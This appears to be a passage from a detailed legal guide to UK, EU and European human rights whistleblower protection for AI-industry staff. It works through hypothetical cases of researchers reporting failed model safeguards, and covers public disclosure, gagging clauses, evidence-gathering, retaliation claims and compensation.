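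To decide whether the disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the wrongdoing is, and whether it is continuing or likely to happen. It also considers whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidence that the employer owes to someone else, such as a customer. If the worker reported earlier, the tribunal considers how the recipient of that report responded or could reasonably have responded, and whether the worker followed the employer's procedure.

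On 30 November most of these factors favour the researcher. The company will say that the MP and the regulators had only a week to act, and the researcher can answer that action after 7 December will come too late to prevent the release. A researcher who called a newspaper on 17 November, one day after the internal report, would have the same trigger but a much weaker case that the disclosure was reasonable.

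Section 43H needs no trigger, but the wrongdoing must be "of an exceptionally serious nature". The conditions on truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply, and the tribunal must pay particular attention to who received the information. The section requires only a reasonable belief that the information is true, but it does not mention belief about seriousness. A tribunal could therefore decide for itself that the danger was not exceptional, and a careful researcher would then lose this protection. A model that gives usable help with attacks on hospitals in 30% of attempts is a strong candidate for exceptional seriousness. Section 43G is still safer for anyone who has already reported internally, while section 43H is more useful to someone who discovers the test results on the Saturday before the release.

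### Taking money for a story

If the researcher accepted £20,000 from a newspaper for an exclusive interview, PIDA would probably not protect that disclosure, even if every word were true, because sections 43G and 43H exclude disclosures made for personal gain. The exclusion depends on the worker's purpose. A fee agreed before the interview is strong evidence that the worker sought personal gain, as is a bet that the company's shares will fall. Accepting a train fare to meet the journalist, or an unexpected prize from a charity a year later, should not matter. The exclusion does not apply to reports to an employer or a prescribed person.

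Section 43L(2) requires tribunals to ignore any reward payable "by or under any enactment", so a worker would not lose this protection because of a reward scheme created by a British statute. It is less clear whether the same applies to American rewards. The SEC is not a prescribed person, so a London researcher who reports to it will usually need to rely on section 43G. "Enactment" in a British statute normally means British legislation, so the company could argue that hoping for an American award counts as seeking personal gain. No British appeal decision appears to have settled this.

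The Directive has no rule against personal gain, and it treats the whistleblower's motives as irrelevant. An engineer who accepts a newspaper's fee is therefore still protected if the other conditions are met, although the fee may make the story less credible.

### The EU conditions for public disclosure

Under Article 15 of the European Union's Directive, a person may make information about a breach public in any one of these situations:

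- **No proper action in time.** The person reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and saw no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- **Danger to the public.** The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible.
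- **Little point in reporting, or a risk in doing so.** The person has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation or have a low prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

The person must also meet the Directive's ordinary conditions on truth and scope. Unlike section 43G, Article 15 adds no general reasonableness test, but an internal report alone never meets the Article's requirements.

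The deadlines mean that the Dublin engineer cannot rely on the first situation before the release. If the engineer reports to the AI Office on 16 November, the three months end in mid-February, ten weeks after the model goes on sale. Even then, the engineer would have to show that the AI Office's response was inadequate by objective criteria. Under the EU recitals, closing a case about a clearly minor breach can be an appropriate response.

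The ground of danger to the public suits the engineer much better. The breach itself must still be very likely, but it need only be one that "may" constitute a danger. A 5% chance of mass deaths therefore helps the engineer more than it helps the researcher, who must meet PIDA's "likely" standard. The recitals expressly include harm to a person's physical integrity.

The company could argue on 16 November that a release three weeks away is not yet an emergency. That argument will be very weak on Friday 4 December if the AI Office has done nothing. The danger may also be "manifest" well before it is imminent, because the test results already show it. Whether the damage is irreversible depends partly on the form of release, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

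A newspaper needs time to check the story, so waiting until 4 December to approach one would delay publication. The engineer could instead approach a journalist a week earlier and ask them to hold publication until the AI Office replies. The Directive defines public disclosure as making information available "in the public domain", so this private conversation is safest if it is clearly meant to lead to publication. A confidential briefing to a campaign group that publishes nothing may count as neither a report nor a public disclosure. In London, section 43G would apply to both conversations.

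The engineer will find it harder to argue that a report would be risky or pointless. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports, which reduces the risk of retaliation. The Directive's examples of when a report would be pointless involve collusion and lost evidence rather than slow officials.

A whistleblower who goes public by name also gives up the confidentiality that the authority would otherwise owe them. The Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly publish false information. It does not replace national laws that protect people who give information to the press, such as Sweden's.

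The American bill on AI whistleblowers is narrower than UK or EU law. Bullock and Arnold note that it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend that it also protect public disclosure where reporting has failed or is futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. That would bring the bill close to Article 15.

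### Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer "in so far as" it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. This applies to settlement agreements as well as employment contracts. The company can pay a departing researcher to drop a claim, if it follows the statutory procedure, but it cannot enforce a term that would stop the researcher from making a protected disclosure to regulators about the failed safeguards.

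This protection covers only a "protected disclosure", so it is less reassuring for a researcher who wants to speak to the press. A ban on talking to journalists is void if the researcher meets the conditions in section 43G or 43H, but may be binding otherwise. The researcher has to judge whether the conditions are met before speaking, long before a tribunal decides the question.

A non-disparagement term, which forbids criticism of the company, works the same way. It cannot stop the researcher from reporting a 30% failure rate to a regulator, but it may well stop them from calling the chief executive reckless on a podcast, because an insult alone is not information about wrongdoing.

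PIDA does not punish an employer for writing a void term, so a term like those in OpenAI's exit agreements can still frighten someone who has not seen a lawyer. Gitau and colleagues want American law to bar employers from impeding protected disclosures, including through such terms. Article 23 of the Directive already requires penalties for people and companies that hinder reporting. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 2025 contains a new measure against gagging terms, but it covers harassment and discrimination, not unsafe AI. The Department for Business and Trade opened a consultation on the measure in April 2026.

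Article 24 of the Directive is wider than section 43J. No agreement, policy or condition of employment, including a clause sending future disputes to private arbitration, may waive or limit the Directive's rights. Under Article 21(2), a person who reports or goes public in accordance with the Directive does not break any restriction on disclosure, whether or not their own employer imposed it, if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An evaluator under Irish law can therefore rely on Article 21(2) against a confidentiality agreement with the developer, which section 43J would usually leave in force in London.

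### Trade secrets

A company may also sue the whistleblower for revealing its secrets. Article 21(7) of the Directive lets the whistleblower rely on a protected report or public disclosure to have the case dismissed, and it covers claims for defamation, breach of copyright and disclosure of trade secrets. Under the recitals, the company must prove that the whistleblower did not meet the Directive's conditions.

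If the concern involves no breach that the Directive covers, the person has to rely on ordinary trade secrets law. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has an exception for revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. A safety researcher could argue that knowingly releasing a dangerous model is wrongdoing even if the release is legal.

PIDA contains no express immunity of this kind. Section 43J removes the contractual term, but the company might still rely on the general duty of confidence that English law imposes on people who receive secrets. The UK's 2018 trade secrets regulations make a disclosure unlawful where it is a breach of confidence, but the courts recognise a public interest defence to such a breach.

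*Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985) is a helpful precedent for AI staff. Two technicians left a company that made breath-testing machines for the police and gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because motorists might be wrongly convicted. Records of failed safety tests on an AI model are similar to those documents. But the court also warned that the police or a regulator will sometimes be a better recipient than a newspaper.

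### Getting hold of the evidence

PIDA protects the disclosure of information but not everything a worker does to obtain it. In *Bolton School v Evans*, a teacher, Michael Evans, wanted to prove that his school's network was insecure. *When is disclosure not disclosure* (Daniel Barnett Employment Law, 2006) reports that he obtained permission in advance and then disabled some of the network's service accounts from a pupil's computer. *Unfair dismissal and protected disclosure* (Liability Risk and Insurance) reports that he told his head of department what he intended to do and told the headmaster afterwards. The school gave him a formal warning. He resigned and claimed constructive dismissal, meaning that the school's conduct had forced him out.

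Evans won at the employment tribunal in 2005 (Snowdon, 2005, *Top school hacker wins job battle*), but lost in the Employment Appeal Tribunal and the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Buxton gave "disclosure" its ordinary meaning, which did not include breaking into the system. The court found that the warning was for "irresponsible conduct, and not for telling his employers" about the weakness, in a passage quoted in *Bolton School v Evans*. According to XpertHR's *Bolton School v Evans*, the wider rule is that PIDA does not protect conduct meant to show that the worker's belief is reasonable.

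AI staff could easily repeat his mistake. An engineer who doubts that a test environment can contain a model might break out of it to prove the point, or a red-teamer might attack a hospital's live system to show what the model can do. The London researcher doesn't have this problem with the 30% figure, because running those tests was the researcher's job. Someone without permission for a test should describe the suspected weakness, ask in writing to test it, and leave the demonstration to a regulator if the company refuses.

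Section 43B(3) removes protection if making the disclosure is an offence, but it does not mention offences committed while obtaining the information. A researcher who opens a manager's account to find test logs may therefore still make a protected disclosure about what the logs show. But the employer can dismiss the researcher for opening the account, if that is the real reason for the dismissal.

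Copying a file is not theft in English law, because information is not property that can be stolen, but taking a company laptop may be. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Taking or passing on personal data without the company's consent can be an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018, though the Act provides a public interest defence. If the logs contain users' names, passing them on could therefore put the disclosure's legal protection at risk.

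The Directive gives more protection here. Under Article 21(3), people are not liable for acquiring the information they report unless the acquisition was a "self-standing criminal offence". The recitals give examples of what a worker may do:

- copy documents they can lawfully open, or take them off the premises, even if their contract forbids it;
- read a colleague's emails, or files they do not normally use for work;
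- photograph the premises, or enter parts of them that they do not usually visit.

National criminal law still applies to hacking, physical trespass and any other method that the country treats as a crime. For example, a law against unauthorised access might cover reading a colleague's emails. A person who commits such a crime can face prosecution for it, but can still use the Directive's defence if the company sues over the disclosure.

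The Dublin engineer may therefore copy test logs that are already accessible through the job, even if a company rule forbids it. The immunity covers only information that the engineer then reports, so if the engineer downloaded 10,000 files and reported ten, the company could still complain about the other 9,990. Evans might have lost under the Directive too, even if he had permission to enter the system, because disabling accounts goes further than acquiring information and may not have been necessary to reveal the weakness.

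### What to include and what to leave out

Article 21(2) covers only information that the person reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach, and the recitals exclude "superfluous information". PIDA has no identical rule, but revealing dangerous details to the public would make it harder to call the disclosure reasonable. The wider the audience, the less the report should contain:

| Material | To a regulator | To a journalist |
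|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, number of attempts and test dates | Yes | Yes |
| Planned release date and management's reply | Yes | Yes |
| Internal memo on the results | The relevant pages | A description, or only the passage that proves the point |
| Full test logs | If the regulator asks, by a secure route | No |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Only if the regulator's experts need them | No |
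| Model weights | No | No |
| Names and data of users | Only if essential | No |
| The company's legal advice | Only after consulting a lawyer | No |

People can understand that the safeguards failed in 60 of 200 attempts without having the model's weights. Publishing the weights would let attackers run the model without safeguards, a worse danger than the one the researcher wants to prevent. A regulator with the power to examine the model can get access from the company. In the EU, Article 16(4) of the Directive also forbids authorities to use trade secrets from a report for anything beyond proper follow-up, but the Directive doesn't impose this duty on journalists.

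The journalist will want proof but can get it without dangerous details. The test dates, the number of attempts and the title of the internal memo are enough to ask the company precise questions. The journalist can also ask a second insider or an independent expert whether the account is credible.

### The European Court of Human Rights' six factors

Where PIDA or the Directive does not clearly protect a disclosure, the worker may still be able to rely on the right to freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU member state. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, hears complaints that a state has breached the Convention.

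The court set out its test for whistleblowers in *Guja v Moldova* (2008). It ruled in favour of Iacob Guja, who lost his job running the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor after he gave a newspaper some letters that suggested political interference in a prosecution. In *Heinisch v Germany* (2011) the court applied the test and ruled in favour of Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse whose employer, a state-owned care company, dismissed her after she filed a criminal complaint about staff shortages.

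The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) refined the test in a case about a private company. Raphaël Halet worked for the accountants PwC and gave a journalist 14 clients' tax returns and two covering letters. A Luxembourg court convicted him and fined him €1,000. As Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*, recounts, he lost before a smaller panel of the Strasbourg court in 2021, to the alarm of whistleblowing groups, and then won in the Grand Chamber by twelve votes to five. The court weighs these factors together, in no fixed order:

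1. **The channel.** A worker should normally tell a superior or an authority before the public. They may go outside directly if the internal channel does not work, if they are likely to suffer retaliation, or if the information concerns the essence of the employer's business. PwC's tax work was legal and part of its normal business, so Halet had nothing to gain from complaining to his manager, and the court accepted that he could go to the media. An AI developer could distinguish its own case by saying that its managers were able to repair the safeguards.
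2. **Authenticity.** The worker must check the information as far as circumstances allow, but an honest mistake after careful checking does not end protection. In *Gawlik v Liechtenstein* (2021) a doctor who wrongly suspected a colleague of killing patients lost, because he had not checked the paper files.
3. **Good faith.** A personal grievance or the hope of payment weakens the case. So can gratuitous personal attacks, or rushing to the media to get as much attention as possible. This factor makes the Convention stricter than the Directive on motive.
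4. **The public interest.** Information about unlawful conduct weighs most, followed by conduct that is legal but "reprehensible", and then by matters that provoke a debate about whether the public is being harmed. Private companies' conduct can qualify, and the interested public may be in another country. A release that breaks no rule but knowingly endangers patients would fit the middle category.
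5. **The harm caused by the disclosure.** *Guja* considered harm to the employer. *Halet* added harm to everyone else, including PwC's clients and the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy. The value of the tax returns to public debate outweighed all of it. For an AI disclosure, this calculation would include attacks that the published details made possible.
6. **The penalty.** Dismissal without notice is the heaviest penalty in employment law and can frighten colleagues into silence. A criminal conviction can do so too, and the court found even Halet's small fine disproportionate.

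Four of the five dissenting judges wrote a joint opinion that accepted most of this but objected to the category of matters that provoke debate. They thought it could cover almost anything, including a political leader's health or bank balance, and so undermine professional secrecy. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argues instead that the court still gave whistleblowers too little protection. The dissenters have a point about uncertainty, because a worker cannot know in advance how judges will weigh six factors. That uncertainty is less of a risk for someone who reports a specific danger to patients than for someone who leaks a company's strategy to start a debate about AI.

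### What the Convention adds to each system

In the UK, the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as possible. The phrase "reasonable in all the circumstances" in sections 43G and 43H is broad enough for a tribunal to use the Strasbourg factors when deciding whether the researcher was right to call a newspaper. The tribunal would find it much harder to ignore an express condition, such as the exclusion for personal gain. An official at the AI Security Institute can bring a claim directly against the department under the Human Rights Act, but a private employee cannot bring one against a company.

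The evaluator may also benefit. In *Halet* the European Court of Human Rights held that a person's actual working relationship matters more than their legal status. That supports a wide reading of section 43K, much as the Supreme Court used the Convention to protect judges in *Gilham*. The developer would answer that the court in *Halet* was concerned with people who depend on an organisation for their work, and that the evaluator depends on the testing firm, not on the developer.

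The Directive's recitals take account of the Strasbourg test, and the Directive is more generous than that test on motive and on direct reports to authorities. The Convention adds most where nobody has broken an EU rule that the Directive covers. An engineer who fears that a badly secured research model will escape cannot use the Directive in a country that has enacted only its minimum, but can ask the national court to weigh the danger under Article 10 of the Convention.

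Such a case may take many years. Halet won in Strasbourg more than ten years after he gave the documents to the journalist, and the court awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

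## Proving retaliation and getting a remedy

Suppose the developer releases the model on 7 December 2026 and dismisses the London researcher on Monday 14 December for "poor collaboration". The researcher had told management, an MP, the HSE and the council about the failed safeguards, and a tribunal would probably accept that these were protected disclosures. The dispute will then be about why the company dismissed the researcher, and the first deadline is a week after the dismissal.

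### The first seven days

An employee who claims that an employer dismissed them for a protected disclosure can ask the tribunal for interim relief, an order that continues their pay until the case ends. They keep the money even if they later lose. Under section 128 of the 1996 Act, they must apply within seven days after the dismissal, so the researcher has until 21 December. If the tribunal makes the order, the employment "continues or is deemed to continue", according to the HSE guidance. Section 130 extends the order to other benefits of the job, so the researcher could argue that the shares continue to vest.

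The tribunal must think it "likely" that the claim will succeed at the full hearing. In *Taplin v Shippam* (1978) the Employment Appeal Tribunal read this as a "pretty good chance", and in *Ministry of Justice v Sarfraz* (2011) it required something nearer to certainty than mere probability. The judge usually decides from documents and argument, without hearing witnesses, so the researcher needs a clear written record ready within the week.

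In the employment tribunal case *Mr David Raw v Force Contracting Services Ltd* (2025), Raw lost his job on 21 March 2025 and applied to the tribunal on 27 March. He represented himself against the company's solicitor at the hearing on 10 April, and the judge refused the application. Other applicants wait much longer. In *Ms F Sheehan v Midas Manors Ltd*, the claimant applied on 9 September 2024, but the tribunal did not serve the claim on her employer until 20 November, ten weeks later.

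Employers object to the cost of interim relief. If the researcher won it and the case took 18 months, the developer would pay £270,000 in salary and could not recover the money even if it won the case. *Island firms could face £200,000 salary bills under 'draconian' whistleblower law* (Darbyshire, 2026) reports a similar complaint on the Isle of Man, which has its own employment law. The strict test addresses much of this objection, because an employer pays only where a judge has already found the claim strong.

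### Conciliation and the six-month limit

Most claimants must contact Acas, the public conciliation service, before they go to a tribunal. A dismissal claim is exempt if it comes with an application for interim relief, but the exemption does not cover a claim about earlier bullying, so the researcher should contact Acas in the same week. Conciliation can now last 12 weeks (Irwin Mitchell, *1 December 2025*).

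The planned extension of the time limit for tribunal claims from three months to six took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Acas. Osborne Clarke says the longer limit applies if the dismissal, or the last in a series of acts, happened on or after that date. The researcher therefore has until 13 June 2027 to bring a claim or start conciliation.

The time limit pauses during conciliation, and the claimant has at least a month afterwards to file. If the researcher first contacted Acas on 13 June and conciliation took the full 12 weeks, the deadline would become 5 October, almost ten months after the dismissal. Irwin Mitchell warns that employers may not learn of a claim for up to a year, by which time witnesses may have left or forgotten what happened. A claimant who relies on colleagues' memories of a meeting has the same problem and should start early.

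The claimant can also use the claim form to ask the tribunal to send a copy to a regulator. The Health and Safety Executive cannot enforce whistleblower protection, but the copy would alert it again to the failed safeguards.

### Detriment and dismissal: two tests of causation

The 1996 Act makes it easier to prove that a disclosure caused a detriment than that it caused a dismissal. Section 47B forbids a detriment "on the ground that" the worker made a protected disclosure. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011) the Court of Appeal held that an employer breaks this rule if the disclosure materially (more than trivially) influenced its decision. Under section 103A, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it.

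Percentages can illustrate the difference, although tribunals do not calculate them. Suppose a manager's decision is based 20% on the researcher's report on the safeguards and 80% on missed deadlines. The researcher should win if the decision is to cut their bonus, but the whistleblowing claim fails if the decision is to dismiss them. A contractor who is a limb (b) worker has an easier test to meet than a dismissed employee, because the contractor claims for a detriment even when the developer ends the contract.

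The claimants in *Fecitt*, three nurses at a walk-in centre, lost even under the easier test. They had correctly reported that a colleague had exaggerated his qualifications. Staff took sides and working relations broke down. Managers took managerial duties away from one nurse, redeployed another and stopped offering shifts to the third. The court accepted that the managers acted to end the conflict, not because of the disclosures, although it told tribunals to view such explanations sceptically when the whistleblower has done nothing wrong. An AI developer could make the same argument if a safety report divided its staff.

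In a detriment claim, section 48(2) requires the employer to show the ground on which it acted. In a dismissal claim, *Kuzel v Roche* (2008) requires the employer to prove its reason for the dismissal if the employee has served long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. The employee must produce some evidence that the disclosure was the real reason. A tribunal that disbelieves the employer may still decide that the true reason was something other than the disclosure, such as a personality clash.

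Employees who have not served long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal have to prove that they were dismissed for whistleblowing. According to Acas, the required period falls from two years to six months on 1 January 2027, which should spare many recent recruits that burden.

### Hidden reasons: *Royal Mail v Jhuti*

The person who dismisses a whistleblower may know nothing about the disclosure. Kamaljit Jhuti, who was on a trial period in a Royal Mail sales team, told her line manager that a colleague seemed to be breaking rules on offering incentives to customers. He pressed her into withdrawing the allegation, then built up a false picture of poor performance. Royal Mail asked another manager to decide whether Jhuti should keep her job. That manager relied on his account, honestly concluded that Jhuti was not good enough, and dismissed her.

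In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the employee had been dismissed for whistleblowing. If someone above an employee in the hierarchy wants them dismissed because of a disclosure, and hides this behind an invented reason that the decision-maker adopts, the hidden reason counts as the employer's reason.

The *Jhuti* ruling would help the London researcher if the head of the safety team invented complaints about collaboration and a personnel director in California acted on them in good faith. It would probably not help if the complaints came from a product manager with no authority over the researcher. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024) that *Jhuti* does not apply to detriment claims. If an innocent manager withholds a bonus because of a colleague's lies, the researcher may need to base the claim on what the colleague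 did.

### Criticising a colleague: *Kong v Gulf International Bank*

Linda Kong was head of financial audit at the London subsidiary of Gulf International Bank. In a draft audit report in October 2018, she warned that a legal agreement the bank used did not protect it properly against certain risks. The bank's head of legal disagreed and came to Kong's office to argue about it. During the dispute, Kong questioned her awareness of the law. The head of legal was upset, complained to senior managers that Kong had attacked her professional integrity, and said she could not keep working with Kong.

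The bank dismissed Kong in December. It told her that her manner had made colleagues unwilling to work with her and cited her criticism of the head of legal. The employment tribunal accepted that Kong had made protected disclosures. It also found that the head of legal had treated her badly because of those disclosures, but Kong had brought that part of her claim too late. Under today's six-month limit, that part might have been in time.

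Kong's main whistleblowing claim, about her dismissal, failed. The tribunal found that the senior managers had dismissed her because they thought she had made an unnecessary personal attack on a colleague's competence, which they saw as part of a wider problem with how she dealt with people. She won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim.

The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's decision in 2022. It held that a tribunal may separate a disclosure from the way the employee made it, if the two really are separable in the minds of those who decided on the dismissal. The conduct need not reach any particular level of seriousness. But the court also told tribunals to examine closely an employer's claim that conduct was the real reason. That claim will be harder to prove if the whistleblower did nothing wrong, or merely caused the upset that any criticism causes.

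*Jhuti* did not help Kong either. The head of legal was not her manager and had not used an invented reason to deceive the people who made the decision. Those people knew about the dispute and had formed their own view of it.

This reasoning is a particular risk for people whose job is to find fault. An internal auditor or red-teamer can hardly report a bad safety test without implying that someone ran it badly. If that person takes offence, the employer can say that it objected to the auditor's tone, not the finding. An auditor may also have several such disputes a year, which together can look like a "wider problem" with colleagues.

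Auditors can reduce the risk by criticising the test rather than the people who ran it. For example, an auditor could write "The test did not give the model internet access, so the failure rate may be too low" instead of "Your team has no idea how to test a model", which adds nothing to the evidence. Some risk remains, because a tribunal asks what motivated the managers, and they may genuinely resent even a polite report. The court's guidance helps most in that situation, because there is little misconduct to separate from the disclosure.

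### Suing a colleague over a dismissal

Employees can sometimes avoid the harder "principal reason" test by suing a colleague. Since 2013 workers have been able to sue co-workers for a detriment, and the employer is normally liable too. Section 47B(2) prevents an employee from claiming a dismissal as a detriment against the employer directly. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), however, the Court of Appeal allowed an employee to sue the people who decided to dismiss him and held that the employer could be liable for their conduct, as Browne Jacobson's *Whistleblowing detriment vs dismissal* explains.

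The researcher would then have to meet only the "material influence" test. They could also receive compensation for injury to feelings, which an ordinary dismissal claim does not provide. The executive who ordered the dismissal could be personally liable.

The Court of Appeal has since questioned *Osipov*. Wicked Vision's owner made Ian Rice, a head of UK sales, redundant, and Rice argued that his dismissal was a detriment. The court was bound to follow *Osipov*. According to Littleton Chambers' *Adam Solomon KC successful in significant Court of Appeal whistleblowing decision*, it would otherwise have ruled out such claims, because the differences in causation and remedy suggested that Parliament had intended two separate regimes.

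In May 2026, the Supreme Court heard the employers' appeals in Rice's case and a linked case. The issues listed in the UK Supreme Court's *Rice (Respondent) v Wicked Vision Limited (Appellant)* include whether the Court of Appeal decided *Osipov* correctly. Anyone planning to sue a colleague over a dismissal should check the outcome first.

### The Directive's presumption of retaliation

The Dublin engineer would start from a stronger position. Once the engineer shows that they made a protected report and suffered a detriment, Article 21(5) of the Directive requires the employer to justify its action. Under the stricter standard in the recitals, the employer would have to prove that the action was "not linked in any way to the reporting". An employer would struggle to meet that standard with an argument like the bank's in *Kong*, because the dispute over the head of legal's competence arose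 directly from the audit finding. But the recitals only guide interpretation, and a court could still accept that serious abuse of a colleague justified a dismissal.

Article 19 forbids retaliation, including threats and attempts, and lists 15 forms of it. These include demotion, bad references, negative appraisals, ostracism, damage to someone's reputation on social media, and referral for psychiatric treatment. British law has no such list, but "detriment" is broad enough to cover most of these when an employer or a colleague does them to a worker.

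The two systems differ more in how they punish retaliation. Article 23 requires effective penalties for people and companies that retaliate or bring vexatious proceedings against whistleblowers. In Ireland, penalising a worker for a protected disclosure is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison and a €250,000 fine. PIDA creates no such offence. Protect's *Failure to Back Whistleblowers Undermines New Anti-Corruption Strategy* puts punishing retaliators first among the reforms the charity wants.

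Irish law also gives the engineer 21 days from a dismissal to ask the Circuit Court for urgent interim relief, three times as long as the researcher has. A complaint to the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment disputes, must ordinarily be made within six months, but the Commission can extend this to 12 months for reasonable cause.

### The researcher's loss in figures

British law places no limit on compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal, so the award depends on what the employee can show they lost. A tribunal can also order the employer to take the employee back, but an employer that refuses only has to pay more compensation.

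The researcher earned £180,000 a year and had £2 million of unvested equity. Suppose the researcher finds no work for nine months, then takes a university job at £120,000 and remains £60,000 a year worse off for two years. Suppose also that the equity would have vested in four annual instalments of £500,000, and that there was an 80% chance each year that the researcher would have stayed. The chance of receiving each instalment is then 80%, 64%, 51.2% and 41%, so the four are worth about £1.18 million in total. The calculation leaves out tax, pension and the small basic award that depends on length of service.

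| Item | Amount | Certain or disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Salary during nine months without work | £135,000 | Fairly certain if the claim succeeds and the researcher looked hard for work |
| Lower salary for the next two years | £120,000 | Disputed: the company will say a better job was available |
| Unvested equity | £1,180,000 | Disputed: depends on staying in the job and on the value of the shares |
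| Injury to feelings | £25,000 | Disputed: requires a detriment claim, for example over bullying before the dismissal |
| **Total** | **£1,460,000** | |
| Largest reduction for bad faith (25%) | −£365,000 | Disputed: depends on motive |
| The researcher's own legal costs | −£100,000 | Almost certain that the researcher must pay them, though the amount varies |

Equity makes up four-fifths of the total, so the parties will argue about it most. The shares were worth £1.55 million if the researcher had a 90% chance of staying each year, and £890,000 if the chance was 70%. The company may rely on a clause in the share plan that excludes compensation for shares lost when employment ends. The researcher has a good answer, because section 203 of the 1996 Act generally voids terms that limit an employee's statutory rights. It should not matter that an American parent granted the shares if they lapsed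 automatically because of the dismissal, rather than by the parent's separate decision.

Tribunals assess injury to feelings using three bands borrowed from discrimination law. The middle band, for serious cases that do not belong in the highest, runs from roughly £12,000 to £37,000.

Workers no longer have to act in good faith to be protected, but a tribunal may still reduce their compensation by up to 25% if they did not. A researcher who sent an accurate report mainly to ruin a rival could lose £365,000 this way. Irish law allows the same maximum reduction if investigating the wrongdoing was not the worker's sole or main motive.

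Each side in a tribunal normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. On these figures, the researcher would keep £1.36 million after winning in full, or about £1 million after the largest reduction for bad faith. A researcher who lost would be £100,000 poorer, and would also owe some of the company's costs if the tribunal found the claim hopeless or the researcher's conduct unreasonable.

A result like Kong's would be worth far less. For dismissals in 2026, compensation for ordinary unfair dismissal is capped at the lower of a year's pay or about £120,000. After legal costs, the researcher would be left with around £20,000. Acas states that this limit ends on 1 January 2027. If the company waited three weeks and dismissed the researcher on 4 January, the researcher could recover the lost equity even through an ordinary claim. The tribunal could still reduce the award because of the researcher's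 own conduct, or because the company might have dismissed them fairly anyway.

Ireland caps compensation for dismissal at five years' pay, even when the reason was a protected disclosure. At the researcher's salary, the cap would be £900,000, though the parties could dispute whether shares count as pay. The engineer is more likely to win than the researcher but may recover less because of the cap. Article 21(8) of the Directive requires "full compensation", so the engineer has grounds to challenge the cap if the loss exceeds it.

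### How well protection works in practice

Grant Thornton carried out the largest recent study of the British system for the Department for Business and Trade, which published it in July 2025. The researchers reviewed 67 publications, interviewed 35 people, including 14 whistleblowers, and held six focus groups. Most of the whistleblowers said their employer had victimised them. Some had won at a tribunal or settled beforehand. But many participants thought claimants lacked the money, knowledge and stamina to take on an employer, and they criticised how much the worker has to prove. Several were surprised to learn that regulators could not protect them.

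The study draws no overall conclusion about whether the law works. It warns that its evidence leans towards bad experiences, because workers whose managers listened and fixed the problem are hard to find. The evidence was collected in late 2023, before the longer time limit.

Nobody has a reliable success rate for these claims. Grant Thornton tried to use an AI model to extract key facts from tribunal judgments given between February 2017 and March 2023, but the results were too inaccurate to use. Even an accurate count of judgments would be hard to interpret, because claims can settle or be withdrawn before a hearing. Suppose that of 100 claims, 60 settle, 25 are withdrawn and 15 go to a hearing, where five succeed. The success rate is 5% of all claims but 33% of those heard, and some of the 60 claimants who settled may have done better than the five who won.

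The number of claims is also hard to interpret. *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) describes a "massive rise" in workers bringing whistleblowing claims to tribunals. Experts cannot tell whether the cause is better protection, worse corporate governance or AI tools that make it quicker to write a complaint. If AI is the cause, tribunals may receive more weak claims, and the success rate could fall without the law becoming less fair.

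Surveys and case studies suggest that retaliation is common. Protect says that more than two-thirds of whistleblowers who call its advice line report serious retaliation, though people with no problems have little reason to call. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found retaliation in 57–67% of well-known cases, most of them American. The lower figure assumes no retaliation in the unclear cases, and the higher figure assumes retaliation in all of them. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers. Blowing the whistle harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%.

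These figures probably overstate the risk of an ordinary internal report, since cases in which a manager thanks the engineer and fixes the model rarely become famous. They are a better guide for someone about to accuse a large company in public. Beri and Baker's cases also include people with little legal protection, so the figures cannot show how much difference a law like PIDA makes.

There is less evidence on the Directive. The European Commission's 2024 report mainly checked whether governments had written its rules into national law. It found weaknesses in the protection against retaliation, including the penalties and the exemptions from liability. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for implementing the Directive late. Article 27 required the Commission to assess the effects of the national laws by December 2025. For this work, governments must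 supply statistics on reports to authorities, investigations and money lost or recovered, but not on retaliation claims. Even if complete, the required statistics could not show how often the reversed burden of proof helps a whistleblower win.

### The October 2026 consultation

The whistleblowing consultation that opened on 12 October also covers a proposed reward scheme at the Serious Fraud Office. Osborne Clarke expects a response in 2027 and notes that the government has set no date for any change. Apart from who should have protection, five proposals matter most for AI staff.

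The proposed duty to have effective procedures would require employers with 50 or more employees to maintain a reporting procedure, explain it in a policy and follow up disclosures. A testing firm with 40 staff would be exempt. Employers would have to take reasonable and proportionate steps to assess each disclosure, but would not have to open a formal investigation every time. Those that breached the duty would face civil penalties. The proposal is close to the duty that ministers rejected in 2025, and it would end employers' freedom to ignore a warning. Employers can reply that good companies already do this and bad ones will write a policy and ignore it. The proposal's value therefore depends on who checks compliance and how large the penalties are.

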